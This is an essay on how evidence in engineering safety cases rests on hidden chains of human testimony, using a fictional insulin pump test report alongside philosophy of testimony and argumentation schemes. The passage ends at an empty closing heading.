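# Exposing hidden testimony behind the evidence in safety cases

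## What counts as evidence in a safety case, and who reports it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineering companies write them for nuclear plants, railways, military aircraft, cars and medical devices, often because a regulator or customer will not accept the system without one. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins explain in *Safety Cases* that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in the UK need one before certification. They trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. It spread after several disasters, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists among them the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. It is unclear whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues found very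 little research on whether work on safety cases does more good than other safety work would.

Most of the evidence in a safety case consists of documents. An evidence item is anything the case cites in support of a claim without further argument, such as a test report, a log or an analysis. It is usually an account, by people the reader has never met, of work the reader did not see, though it can look like a direct view of how the system behaves. If the account is wrong, the case's conclusion can be false even if the reasoning built on that account has no errors.

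The developer of a system normally writes its safety case, and an assessor inside or outside the developer's organisation judges whether it is adequate. For infusion pumps sold in the United States, the manufacturer writes the case and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses it. The FDA's non-binding 2014 guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, which covers insulin pumps, recommends that manufacturers submit their information as a safety case. FDA reviewers also use data from pumps already on the market to check the arguments. Apart from such data and any factory inspection, they work from the manufacturer's documents. Yuan and Kelly (2011) point out in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* that a good review needs someone to defend the case and someone to attack it, and that too often nobody attacks it.

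### Claims, argument and evidence

The FDA guidance describes the usual three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about a property of the system or of some part of it. Evidence is the information on which the argument is based, which includes facts, analyses, research conclusions, test data and expert opinions. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim, usually through intermediate claims. Test data also depend on somebody's word, though less visibly than expert opinions do.

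This way of laying out an argument owes a lot to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1958 work on informal logic shaped the early research on safety cases. In Toulmin's scheme, data (or grounds) are the particular facts offered in support of a claim, a warrant is the general rule that connects the data to the claim, and backing is the reason for trusting that rule. For a pump, the datum might be that 400 tests produced no overdose, and the claim that the pump will not overdose a patient. The warrant would be that software which passes a well-chosen set of tests behaves the same way in use, and the backing would be whatever experience or statistics support that rule. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, equate evidence with Toulmin's data and combine warrant and backing into "argument".

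Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls Toulmin's influence on safety cases unfortunate. Toulmin had in mind fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and he gave up the principle that reasoning can be checked separately from its subject matter. The disagreement makes little difference for hidden testimony, because "400 tests produced no overdose" is a premise on either view. Toulmin's backing supports the warrant and logic checks the inference, but neither establishes the premise. Someone who doubts the premise needs a further argument with that premise as its claim.

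Two diagram notations are widely used. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York, a rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A slanted box holds a strategy, which explains how smaller goals support a larger one. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to the evidence at the end of a line of argument. Arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it, and other symbols show context, assumptions and justifications. The reference definition is the Assurance Case Working Group (ACWG)'s *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021). The claims-argument-evidence notation, from the consultancy Adelard, usually has ovals for claims, rounded boxes for arguments and rectangles for evidence, with arrows running from the evidence up to the claim. Rushby sees a more substantial difference in emphasis, with claims-argument-evidence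 focusing more on justifying each step, sometimes at length, and GSN more on the overall structure.

In GSN, a solution presents a reference to an evidence item, according to Astah's tool manual, *Model Elements in GSN*. The solution's circle therefore contains a pointer, such as "Test report 17", and the report is stored elsewhere. This matters for hidden testimony because the diagram doesn't show the tests or name the people who ran them.

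Bishop and colleagues come close to addressing this gap. They propose one tree of claims about the system and another about the safety case itself, including the quality of its evidence. "The tests took place as reported" would belong in the second tree. Later work uses the term "confidence argument" for an argument for trusting a step or an item of evidence. The FDA also recommends a separate "confidence case", but its focus there is the completeness of the hazard analysis, and it says little about whether anyone ran the tests as described.

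### Four hundred tests of an insulin pump

Yuan and Kelly use an example from Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*, an insulin pump. The device reads a blood sugar sensor, computes how much insulin the patient needs and drives a small pump to deliver it. Insulin overdose is the first of its eight listed hazards, and the software has a limit on any single dose, maxDose. One step in the argument is that 400 verification tests show no dose above maxDose, so the largest single dose the pump computes will not exceed maxDose.

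Yuan and Kelly ask how rigorous the testing was and whether the testers performed it properly. They suggest that the developer might answer the second question by appealing to the testers' experience. So a single question about the number 400 already leads to an appeal to someone's reputation. They also describe an argument from process, in which the testers followed a standard and therefore tested properly. (The standard in their example concerns porous medical packaging, which seems an odd choice for dosing software.) But somebody also has to report that the testers followed the standard.

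The example below shows how the citation might have reached the safety case. The people and details are fictional, except for the 400 tests and the dose limit, which come from Yuan and Kelly.

| Step | What comes out of it | What someone has to vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer runs the tests | 412 runs on a pump on a test bench | The bench pump has the right software version, and the simulated sensor works |
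| A script writes the log | One line per run, "pass" or "fail" | The test oracle, the rule that decides pass or fail, is sound |
| A test lead summarises the log | "400 tests, no dose above maxDose" | The summary omits no run that should count |
| A quality manager signs the summary | A signed test report | The team followed its procedure, and the summary agrees with the log |
| A safety engineer cites the report | A GSN solution, "Test report 17" | The citation copies the result faithfully and attaches it to the right claim |

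Each row is a reporting link, a step at which someone passes on a result or states that work took place. Together, these links make a testimony chain, the series of statements between the work and the evidence item in the safety case. In the script's row, whoever wrote the script is responsible for the statement.

The software version is easy to get wrong. Suppose the engineer tests build 41 on Monday, and on Tuesday a developer changes the dose calculation and the company ships build 42. All 400 results are still true, but only of build 41, which no patient will use.

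An unsound oracle is harder to notice. Suppose the script reads maxDose from the same configuration file as the pump, and the file has 25 units where the requirement has 2.5. The pump can then compute up to ten times the permitted dose, and the script will still write "pass" 400 times.

The other twelve runs stopped early, and the test lead left them out because they looked like faults in the bench. The test lead may have been right. But if one of them stopped just after the pump computed an enormous dose, the summary omits the most important result, even though all 400 results in it are correct. The safety engineer can also make mistakes when copying from the report, such as citing the report on last year's model or writing "daily dose" where the report has "single dose".

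Under the FDA guidance, manufacturers should describe, for every verification test, the unit under test and how it relates to the finished device, the acceptance criteria, the method and apparatus, the results, and their analysis of the results. This covers the version and the oracle fairly well, because the manufacturer has to state which unit it tested and what counts as passing. The list omits who ran the tests and how many runs were excluded, though a manufacturer may well keep those records elsewhere.

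### Testimony, and who is in a position to know

Testimony is a statement that a person or organisation offers as a reason to believe its content. The statement can be spoken, written or implied by a signature. Philosophers use the word for both speech and written text, as the encyclopedia article *Testimony* explains, so a test report counts as testimony.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes C. A. J. Coady's strict definition, on which a statement is testimony only if it really is evidence for what it says, the speaker has the relevant competence, authority or credentials, and it bears on an unresolved question for people who need evidence. Elizabeth Fricker doesn't restrict the subject matter or the speaker's relation to it. Her looser view seems to suit safety cases better. On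 Coady's definition, the signature of a manager who isn't competent to judge the tests would not be testimony, so an assessor looking for testimony would miss a signature that deserves suspicion.

Jennifer Lackey's account, in the same entry, distinguishes what a speaker reasonably intends to convey from what a hearer reasonably takes the speaker to convey. Signatures show why this distinction might be useful. The quality manager may sign to confirm that the form is complete, while the assessor takes the signature to mean that the tests were sound. Both can be reasonable, and the assessor then has an assurance that nobody meant to give.

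A source is in a position to know a fact if they had access to it, for example by running or watching the test. The engineer is in a position to know which build was on the bench. The test lead is in a position to know this only if they went and looked, but does know which runs the summary leaves out. The quality manager, who works from documents, may know neither. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that testimony depends on sources such as perception and memory, which do not depend on testimony. A chain of reports about the pump therefore has to begin with someone who observed something.

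Sometimes no one person has evidence for the whole of a claim. The newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses a report by the 47-member UN Population Commission, in which different members research the population trends of North, Central and South America. Until the report comes out, no single member has evidence for the combined claim. "400 sound tests of the shipping software, no overdose" can be a claim of the same kind. The engineer knows the build, the script's author knows the oracle, and the test lead knows the count, but it is the department that makes the combined claim.

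### Why a machine-written log still depends on people

A script that writes the log removes some of the risk, because nobody has to retype 400 numbers or rely on memory. If the script also computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes when anyone alters the file, and stores it somewhere safe, a reviewer can check that the log has not changed since.

Readers can't confirm the set-up from the log alone. A line such as "build 42, pass" contains the number 42 because someone typed it into a settings file, or because the script queried the pump and got back a label that someone had typed earlier. The same line would appear if the simulated sensor were feeding the pump one constant reading all afternoon. The FDA also wants manufacturers to describe how the bench unit relates to the finished device. That relation is not an event in the test, so an engineer has to assert it.

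People also decide which logs to keep. An assessor who receives a folder of 400 log files can't tell from the folder whether the script produced 400 or 412. Serial numbers help, and automatically uploading every run to a server that the testers cannot edit helps more. The assessor must then rely, at least initially, on whoever set up the script and the server to explain how they work. This is still an improvement, because the assessor can inspect the configuration but can't inspect discarded logs.

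### Four ways a link can fail

The misplaced decimal point in maxDose is an example of **honest error**. Everyone in the chain is sincere, so asking them again will produce the same answer. Re-performance (repeating the work instead of relying on the report) can catch the error, but only if the person repeating the tests does not reuse the faulty configuration file.

The twelve missing runs may be an example of omission. Every statement in the summary is true, so checking each result against its log won't reveal it. The assessor has to ask whether any runs were left out.

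**Work not done.** After a software change, the test lead might sign for repeat tests that nobody ran, perhaps because the last ten repeats found nothing. In *Warning letters target OOS investigations, testing violations*, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the FDA warned a Chinese manufacturer for not testing the sterility of products labelled as sterile.

**Fabrication** is making a record of work that did not happen, or changing the record of work that did. RAPS's *FDA warns firm in India for falsified logbooks* reports on a drugmaker that submitted such records to the agency. FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024) warns that a growing number of outside laboratories that test medical devices make up data or copy it from other device submissions. It tells device makers to verify all test results independently,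 but concedes that an individual firm may find it hard to recognise copied data. Copied results can be real measurements of a different device, so they need not look odd.

The FDA is better placed because it holds submissions from many firms. In a letter to a laboratory in Suzhou, the FDA concluded that the laboratory had copied results from other studies or created false or otherwise invalid data. The studies tested biocompatibility, or whether a device's materials harm the body. The FDA had shared its data analyses with the laboratory in October 2025 and received a reply in November.

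None of this shows how often reports are false. The FDA's warning gives no figure, and enforcement records probably overstate the share of fabrication, because an honest mistake or a quietly dropped run is much less likely to lead to a public letter. Fabrication at a laboratory also affects device makers whose own studies there were genuine, because they can lose the use of their data. FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* lists three laboratories, including the one in Suzhou, and the agency will reject all data from all studies at each of them until the laboratory adequately addresses the problem.

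## What an evidence item asserts and when a report may be accepted

Nobody can agree or disagree with a label such as "Test report 17". The safety engineer who put it in the GSN diagram wants readers to believe something because of the report, and an assessor has to work out what that is before finding out whose word the argument depends on.

### From a document to a statement

Sun and Kelly's *Elaborating the Concept of Evidence in Safety Cases* (2012) compares how different disciplines understand evidence and proposes a model of it for safety cases, because researchers had written much less about evidence than about argument. Sun and Kelly call the minimal assertions that someone can draw from the source data "evidence assertions". These assertions connect the evidence to the argument. For the pump, the source data are the contents of Test report 17, and an evidence assertion might be "400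 tests produced no dose above maxDose". "The pump will never compute a dose above maxDose" goes beyond the data, so it belongs in the argument, where someone has to defend it.

It is less clear how small a "minimal" assertion should be. An evidence item could assert "400 tests produced no dose above maxDose" or only "The test lead reported that 400 tests produced no dose above maxDose". The assessor can confirm the second, smaller assertion by opening the report, but has to believe the test lead to accept the first. If the safety engineer starts from the larger assertion, readers accept the test lead's testimony without noticing.

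Sun (2012), in *Establishing Confidence in Safety Assessment Evidence*, applied a model of evidence to safety assessment models, which are harder to summarise than a count of tests. Engineers often cite safety assessment models as important evidence, although there is little guidance on how to evaluate them. One of Sun's remedies is to look for inconsistencies between models, which can expose a mistake without anyone having to trust the modeller. However, this check won't reveal a wrong input that the models share. Sun evaluated the approach mainly through examples and case studies, so it is unclear whether working assessors would find more errors with it.

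The term "evidence assertion" has a second meaning in OMG's *SACM 1.0b2 FTF*, which comes from the drafting of a standard data model for assurance cases (safety cases and their equivalents for other properties such as security). There, evidence assertions are statements about the evidence, for example that a document is original or derived, that it is complete, or that it supports a claim directly. These assertions are relevant to testimony because a derived document has at least one more reporting link behind it than its original. But someone first has to settle what the document is supposed to establish, which is the purpose of Sun and Kelly's assertions.

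Once there is a definite assertion, people can ask how it might be false. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, separates this question from doubts about the claim and doubts about the reasoning. In the paper's example, a static analysis tool examines program code without running it, and the assertion is that the code contains no errors of the kind such analysis can detect. That could be false if the tool misses some of those errors, if engineers used it incorrectly, if a reviewer overlooked a real error among the possible ones, or if some of the code never went through the tool. An assessor who has only the tool's output must take somebody's word on all four points, including the tool vendor's on the first, even though the output looks impersonal.

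Goodenough also notes that people call evidence "strong" in two senses. Sometimes they mean it is probably valid, as when they compare a video with an eyewitness, and sometimes they mean it would support the conclusion well, as DNA does in identifying a person. The 400 pump tests could be strong in the second sense but weak in the first.

### Why any evidence item could become an argument

Engineers also use the word "evidence" for different kinds of thing. Graydon and Holloway (2015), in *"Evidence" Under a Magnifying Glass*, found that few widely cited works on safety cases define it, even though the usual definitions of a safety case depend on it. Judging by the examples in those works, the word covers processes for finding things out, the information that results, and documents. For the pump, these are the testing, the 400 results and Test report 17. Someone who says "our evidence is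 400 tests" seems to be offering the testing, but they hand over the document, and the assessor has to rely on the whole testimony chain to get from the document to the testing.

Graydon and Holloway also point out that further argument could replace any item of evidence. The safety engineer could replace "Test report 17" with the goal "An engineer ran 400 tests on build 42", supported by an installation record and the raw logs. An argument about who installed the software and how they confirmed the version could then replace the installation record. Standard models of informal argument give no clear guidance on when to stop arguing and cite evidence. Law has practical rules for this, including conditions that a thing must meet before a court will receive it as evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* explains. Graydon and Holloway want a similar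 practical scheme for safety arguments and propose an extension to GSN to go with it.

At present the stopping point depends partly on who is reading. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), which applies assurance cases to data-driven technologies, allows a reviewer who trusts the developer to accept a bare claim as evidence without asking for documents. Many reviews probably work this way. But a second reviewer who doesn't know the developer would find a claim with no support and no explanation. In another of the paper's examples, a single equality impact assessment supports two claims. If the people who wrote the assessment got it wrong, both claims could lose their support.

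### The NASA reconstruction

McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, offer a procedure for expanding an evidence item into an argument. Their first example is a rock on the floor beyond a broken window, which may be evidence that a rock broke the window or that a rock scratched the floor, depending on the question. So a thing is only ever evidence of something else, and calling it evidence is giving an argument with some of the premises missing. They also think the word is loaded, because people who call X evidence of Y usually suggest that X is true, that the step from X to Y is a good one and that Y is probably true, and they may not have argued for any of this.

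The procedure has four steps.

1. State the evidence as a proposition X, which can be true or false. "A photograph of the rock" doesn't qualify, but "there is a rock on the floor beyond the broken window" does.
2. State the conclusion Y in the same way, for example "a rock broke the window".
3. Imagine a smart and generally well-informed opponent who accepts X and denies Y. Work out what else the opponent might believe that would justify the denial, and add the contrary beliefs as premises. The opponent might think that the rock was already there before the window broke, so one premise is that it was not.
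4. Put all of this into a non-deductive argument, with a qualifier such as "likely" that fits the amount of support.

Step 3 keeps the list short by leaving out whatever both sides accept, such as the fact that a rock can break a window. Step 4 is needed because a watertight argument would require a premise that claims too much. Adding "if all of the above is true, then a rock broke the window" makes Y follow with certainty, but that premise could be false, since somebody could have broken the window with a hammer, taken the hammer away and put a rock on the floor. McCardel and colleagues also advise readers to doubt any precise figure for the strength of evidence.

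One of their engineering examples is an Aircraft Functional Hazard Assessment, a type of hazard analysis. X is that someone has carried out the assessment, and Y is that the aircraft-level hazards are known and adequately characterised. An opponent might object that the staff were inexperienced or incomplete, that the design changed afterwards, or that the crew won't react to an emergency in the way the analysts assumed. The reconstruction therefore gains four premises:

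- appropriate personnel conducted the assessment, following standard practice
- the specifications they assumed for the aircraft and its operation are accurate
- their assumptions about how the crew will deal with hazardous states are accurate
- the relevant regulators have endorsed the assessment process

With these in place, McCardel and colleagues rate Y "very likely".

The phrase "appropriate personnel" reveals the hidden testimony. A citation of the hazard assessment doesn't show that the assessment's value depends on who took part. The assessor can ask for CVs and an attendance list, but a CV is a statement by its owner, and an attendance list is someone's statement that these people took part. The regulators' endorsement is an attestation, a formal statement by a responsible party. The assessor can confirm with the regulators that they made it, but they endorsed the process in general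 and may know nothing about how the team followed it on this aircraft. The premise about specifications is easier to check, because the assessor can compare the assumed specifications with the current design.

In another example, X already contains testimony, because it reports that someone "deemed" a piece of aviation software to meet the objectives of DO-178C, a standard for airborne software. One of the added premises is that qualified people made that judgement, and McCardel and colleagues remark that no assessor has time to recheck every part of every development document. Even an assessor who completely believes the auditors still needs the premise that meeting the standard makes the software good enough. In *Reducing Our Ignorance*, Holloway and Johnson expect that for any given standard one could find respected experts who think satisfying it justifies no confidence at all, and others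 who think it justifies confidence beyond a reasonable doubt.

The procedure can miss hidden testimony because the imagined opponent always accepts X. In the hazard example, X is that the assessment took place, so nobody in the exercise asks whether it did. This rules out the two most serious ways a reporting link can fail, work not done and outright fabrication, before the exercise can consider them. McCardel and colleagues offer a distinction that can fix this: the presence of the rock is evidence, and a photograph of the rock is evidence of that evidence. An assessor who has only the photograph should start from the photograph, so X should state what the document contains. The opponent can then accept X and still deny that the work happened.

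Step 3 also depends on what the opponent knows. Engineers who have used the same laboratory for years may all assume that it runs the tests it reports, and so leave that premise off the list. Someone who has read the FDA's 2024 warning about fabricated device data would include it.

### The pump tests, reconstructed

For the pump, X is "Test report 17 contains the statement that 400 tests produced no dose above maxDose", and Y is "the largest single dose the pump computes will not exceed maxDose". An informed opponent could accept X but deny Y on at least six grounds, each of which produces a premise.

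| Premise | Does it rest on testimony? |
|---|---|
| X. The report contains the statement | No. The assessor can read it |
| B1. Someone ran the tests and got these results | Yes, from the engineer and from whoever set up the logging |
| B2. The software under test is the software that patients will get | Yes, as to what was on the bench. The assessor can check the shipped version |
| B3. The script used the dose limit in the requirement | Partly. The assessor can read the script, but needs someone's word that this script and these settings were the ones in use |
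| B4. The report leaves out no run that should count | Yes, from the test lead |
| B5. The simulated sensor behaves like the real one | Yes, unless the assessor compares the two |
| B6. The 400 tests cover the conditions that matter in use | Mostly not. It is a judgement that the assessor can examine from the list of tests |

If all of these are true, Y is likely. B6 is the premise that engineers would normally expect to argue about, and it would be needed even if the assessor had watched every test. The other five are about what happened during the tests and afterwards, and a GSN diagram that goes straight from the claim to "Test report 17" shows none of them.

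*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) lists the tools and techniques behind an item, and the experience of the person who created it, among the secondary factors that can affect an assessor's confidence. Judging by the table, such factors seem to help with some premises much more than with others. The engineer's long experience is a good reason to think that they know how to install build 42, but a poor reason to think that they installed it on the Monday in question.

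Separating the premises also makes it easier to see what a check would achieve. If the assessor reruns some of the tests on a shipped pump, with an independently written script, the new results don't depend on B2 or B3. The rerun adds very little support for B4, since the assessor still won't know what happened in the runs the test lead left out.

### The regress

Each premise that rests on testimony raises the question of why anyone should believe the person who gave it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) met this problem in a set of argument templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They split the claim that some evidence demonstrates X in two: the evidence purports to demonstrate X, and it is trustworthy. The developer can support the second claim by showing that the evidence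 is consistent, traceable and reliable, using facts about good process, competent people, configuration management tools and security. But those facts need trustworthy evidence too, and Bloomfield and colleagues note on their diagram that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive".

In the pump case, the assessor might trust the report because the testers are competent, and believe they are competent because of a training record. A training manager signed the record, so the assessor then needs a reason to believe the training manager. The opening pages of Adelard's document provide a real example. They name one person who verified the document and another, Robin Bloomfield, one of its authors, who approved it. They also state that Adelard did the work under a quality management system certified to ISO 9001, and give a registration number from the certifier, BSI. A reader who wonders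 whether anyone really reviewed the document can follow this trail to BSI, but then has to ask the same question about BSI's auditors.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that when the same reasons for trust apply throughout a case, the developer might gather them under one separate top-level claim. This avoids repetition and probably gets the reasons more attention than if they were scattered across footnotes, but it doesn't end the regress. They also recommend connecting evidence only to a claim that is "an agreed fact". That gives a stopping point, though a developer and an assessor can agree on something neither of them has checked. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) leaves a person to judge whether the evidence has enough weight to cross some threshold, and that person still has to decide how much to discount a report of work they did not see.

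The assessor can also stop at direct observation, by watching the tests or repeating them. This works for the assessor, but it adds another reporting link for everyone who later relies on the assessor's report.

### Where philosophers would let the assessor stop

Philosophers have argued for nearly three centuries about when a person may accept someone else's word, and their answers imply different stopping points.

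In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume held that people are right to believe witnesses only because experience has shown them that reports usually agree with the facts. Trust should therefore depend on how reliable reports have proved in experience. It should be lower when witnesses contradict one another, are few, or have an interest in what they affirm. Hume also wanted better testimony for less probable events.

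On this view the assessor may stop at a source whose earlier reports have turned out to be true. If a regulator has repeated thirty of a laboratory's studies and got the same results each time, the thirty-first needs less scrutiny. The developer's own test department always has an interest in a pass, so it should need a better record than an independent laboratory. Such records are hard to get. Holloway and Johnson observe that companies have legal and business reasons to keep secret exactly how they satisfy standards, so outsiders have little to compare. The record must also cover the kind of claim being accepted. A test lead whose totals have always been correct may have no record of noticing when the wrong software build was tested.

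C. A. J. Coady argues in *Testimony: A Philosophical Study* (1992) that nobody can meet Hume's standard. If "experience" means one person's own observations, no one has checked nearly enough reports. If it means the shared experience of humanity, each person knows about that mostly from other people's reports, so the justification is circular. Assessors are in a similar position, since they have probably repeated only a handful of tests themselves and know about a laboratory's good record from audit reports, which are also testimony.

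The circle is a smaller problem in a review than in philosophy. Hume has to justify relying on testimony in general, whereas the assessor only has to decide about one laboratory and can take the auditors' word in the meantime, provided the auditors didn't get their information from the laboratory. Elizabeth Fricker defends a roughly similar position, in which hearers don't have to justify testimony as a whole but should watch each speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence.

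Default trust goes back to Thomas Reid's *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). Reid thought that people have a natural tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others tell them. He argued that if belief in testimony came from experience, it would be weakest in children, but children believe almost anything until they are deceived. Coady also defends trust as the starting point, arguing in part that nobody could understand a language whose speakers' reports had no regular connection with the facts.

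An assessor who follows Reid and Coady may stop at the first report that gives no particular reason for doubt. Some default seems unavoidable, since a large safety case can cite far more documents than anyone could trace to their origins. But Coady's argument is about testimony as a whole, so it is compatible with a great many false reports in one area, such as those from laboratories whose paying clients want a pass. Default trust also relies on warning signs, and omitted runs or copied data may not produce any, in which case the assessor would stop at the link that needed checking.

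John Hardwig starts instead from the fact that experts have to depend on one another. The main example in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is a physics paper whose 99 authors measured the lifetime of a type of subatomic particle. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues arrived at particular numbers. Hardwig concludes that a person can have good reason to believe a result without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to believe that someone else does. *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) goes further, arguing that trust is more basic than evidence in such fields because researchers cannot get the evidence without trusting their colleagues. For Hardwig, a trustworthy colleague is truthful, competent and conscientious, and knows where their own competence ends.

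If Hardwig is right, an assessor can't insist on first-hand knowledge of everything. Repeating all the work behind the pump would take a software engineer, a sensor specialist and a clinician, and the assessor is unlikely to be all three. The assessor therefore has to ask about the people behind the results as well as the results themselves. Whether those people know the limits of their competence is especially relevant to signatures like the quality manager's, because a truthful person may sign without realising that the signature calls for a judgement they can't make.

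The comparison with physics overstates the scrutiny the pump maker faces. Physicists have rivals who want to prove them wrong, while a company's test report may go to only one regulator. Assessors can also depend on a developer's word to different degrees. An assessor who can't repeat 400 tests may be able to repeat ten, and can choose which ten after the developer has submitted the report.

This seems to favour scrutinising some premises more than others. Default trust is reasonable when an error would soon show up elsewhere, as a wrong report number would. Hume's demand looks more appropriate when an error would leave no trace and the person reporting gains from a pass. For the missing runs, the assessor would want either a checked record of the test lead's earlier summaries or access to an automatic log of every run, which the test lead can't edit. If neither is available, the assessor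 can at least write down that this line of the argument ultimately rests on the test lead's word.

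## Questions that argument theory asks of a witness or an expert

Once an assessor knows that part of an argument rests on the test lead's word, the next step is to question the test lead. Asking "Did you do the tests properly?" won't distinguish a careful tester from a careless or dishonest one, because all three would say yes. Philosophers who study everyday arguments have been collecting more useful questions since the 1960s, many of them about witnesses and experts. Yuan and Kelly adapted the philosophers' method to safety cases.

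### Arguments that hold until someone finds a weakness

An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of reasoning that supports a conclusion without proving it. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (Reed and Walton, 2002) gives the example of two hikers who see what look like bear tracks and conclude that a bear has used the trail. Their inference is reasonable, even though a trickster could have planted the tracks. Each scheme has its own critical questions, which are standard questions about its weak points. Arthur Hastings paired schemes with questions in his 1963 doctoral thesis, and the philosopher Douglas Walton described 25 schemes in a 1996 book.

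New information can ruin an argument without showing that its conclusion is false. *On a razor's edge* (Walton, 2014) uses John Pollock's distinction between a rebutter, which is a reason to think the conclusion false, and an undercutter, which only breaks the connection between the reason and the conclusion. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Someone who learns that a red light is shining on it loses that reason, though the object may still be red.

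For the insulin pump, a log showing a dose above maxDose would be a rebutter. Evidence that the bench pump had build 41 would be an undercutter, because the shipped software may still be safe but the 400 results would no longer give much reason to think so. Most failures in a testimony chain are undercutters. A developer can therefore truthfully reply that nobody has shown the pump to be unsafe, but this doesn't repair the argument.

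### Position to know, witness testimony and expert opinion

Three of Walton's schemes deal with relying on what someone says. In all three, the conclusion is that the statement, p, is plausibly true.

| Scheme | Premises | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Position to know | The source is in a position to know about a subject that includes p. The source asserts p | Is the source in a position to know whether p is true? Is the source honest and reliable? Did the source assert p? |
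| Witness testimony | The witness was there at the time, and so is in a position to know whether p is true. The witness asserts p | Does the witness believe what they said? Does it correspond to what happened? How well could they observe it? |
| Expert opinion | The source is an expert in a field that includes p. The source asserts p | How credible is the expert? Is p in their field? What did they say that implies p? Are they personally reliable? Do other experts agree? Do they have evidence? |

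Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, quotes the first scheme from a 2008 book by Walton, Reed and Macagno, and points out that two of its three questions are only about whether the premises are true. Only the question about honesty adds something new. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Argumentation Schemes*, treat the other two schemes as special cases of the first. An expert is in a position to know because of a period of study, and a witness because they were present at a particular place and time. The witness questions in the table are adapted from David Schum's work on evidence. A 2003 article on witness testimony by Bex, Prakken, Reed and Walton discussed Schum's tests but, as Bench-Capon and Atkinson note, gave no specific critical questions of its own.

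Walton divides the question about an expert's personal reliability into three narrower ones, about bias, honesty and conscientiousness. Reed and Walton take two examples from a logic textbook. A family doctor who makes claims about nuclear fusion fails the question about field of expertise. The chairman of a tobacco company who told Congress that smoking isn't addictive has a problem with bias, because he had an obvious motive to lie.

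None of the six expert questions is about whether the expert was present. A consultant with thirty years' experience of insulin pumps could do well on most of them without having been at the tests. A temporary technician who watched every run may not know whether 400 tests are enough, but can tell the assessor that the bench lost power twice. Expert opinion and witness testimony also need different corroboration. Any competent programmer can give a second opinion on whether the script's rule for "pass" is sound, but only someone who was in the room, or a record made there, can confirm which build was on the bench.

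A case that Walton analyses illustrates the difference. In 1985 the J. Paul Getty Museum bought a statue of a standing youth for seven million dollars. The geologist Stanley Margolis found that magnesium had leached out of its surface and concluded that this must have taken many centuries, so the statue could not be a forgery. In the 1990s the marine chemist Miriam Kastner weakened his opinion by producing the same effect in a laboratory. The statue's ownership history depended on a Swiss collector's account, and a supporting letter dated 1952 had a postcode that did not exist until 1972. The laboratory result and the postcode each exposed a problem that the other could not have. The museum's label reads "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery".

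Botting adds that testimony from a witness or an expert can't justify more confidence than the source expressed. This rule is easy to break in a testimony chain. Suppose the engineer writes "no high doses, but I'd repeat the last fifty, the sensor was acting up", and the test lead shortens this to "400 tests, no dose above maxDose". The number is right, but the test lead has made the engineer sound more certain than they were.

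### Ten schemes for safety engineering

Yuan and Kelly derived ten schemes from the literature on computer system safety.

| Scheme | Reasoning | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard avoidance | The developer has addressed every identified hazard, so the system is acceptably safe | Is the list complete? Is it accurate? Are the controls adequate? |
| Functional decomposition | Each safety-related function is safe and they don't interact dangerously, so the system is safe | Is the list of functions complete? |
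| Fault tree analysis | A diagram of causes gives the hazard a probability, so that is its probability | Are the causes right? Are they independent? Are their probabilities accurate? Does past experience agree? |
| Historical data | The event has been rare, so it will be rare | Is the source credible? Do other sources agree? Does the figure justify the label, such as "improbable"? Is the past a guide to the future? Has the system changed? |
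| Formal verification | A mathematical analysis shows that the software conforms to its specification, so it does | Did the analysts perform it properly? |
| Verification testing | Tests show that the software meets its specification, so it does | How rigorous were the tests? Did the testers perform them properly? |
| Validation testing | Tests under operating conditions show that the system is safe, so it is | Do the conditions match real use? Are the results statistically significant? Did the testers perform the tests properly? |
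| Diverse evidence | Several items each support the claim, so it is true | Are the items independent? |
| Redundancy | The system has duplicate components, so it is reliable | Is their shared specification correct? Do their designs differ? |
| Development process | The team used a standard process, so it did the work properly | Does the process suit the case? Was the team experienced enough? Was it short of time or money? |

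Of Yuan and Kelly's ten schemes, only the one for historical data includes a question about the credibility of a source. They illustrate that question with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Yet people's experience matters in six of the schemes. Yuan and Kelly suggest appealing to it to defend a list of hazards, a list of functions, a formal verification and both kinds of testing, and they include a question about it in the scheme for the development process.

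The scheme for diverse evidence could also expose hidden testimony, with a small extension. Yuan and Kelly explain that two items of evidence can seem independent but rely on the same faulty data. They also explain that using different theories, as testing and static analysis do, matters more than applying one theory in different ways. Shared testimony can cause the same problem as shared data. If the pump maker both tests the software and verifies it mathematically, the two methods have little in common technically, but if both teams got their copy of the software from one engineer who labelled build 41 as build 42, both results are about the wrong software.

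### Why experience is an incomplete answer

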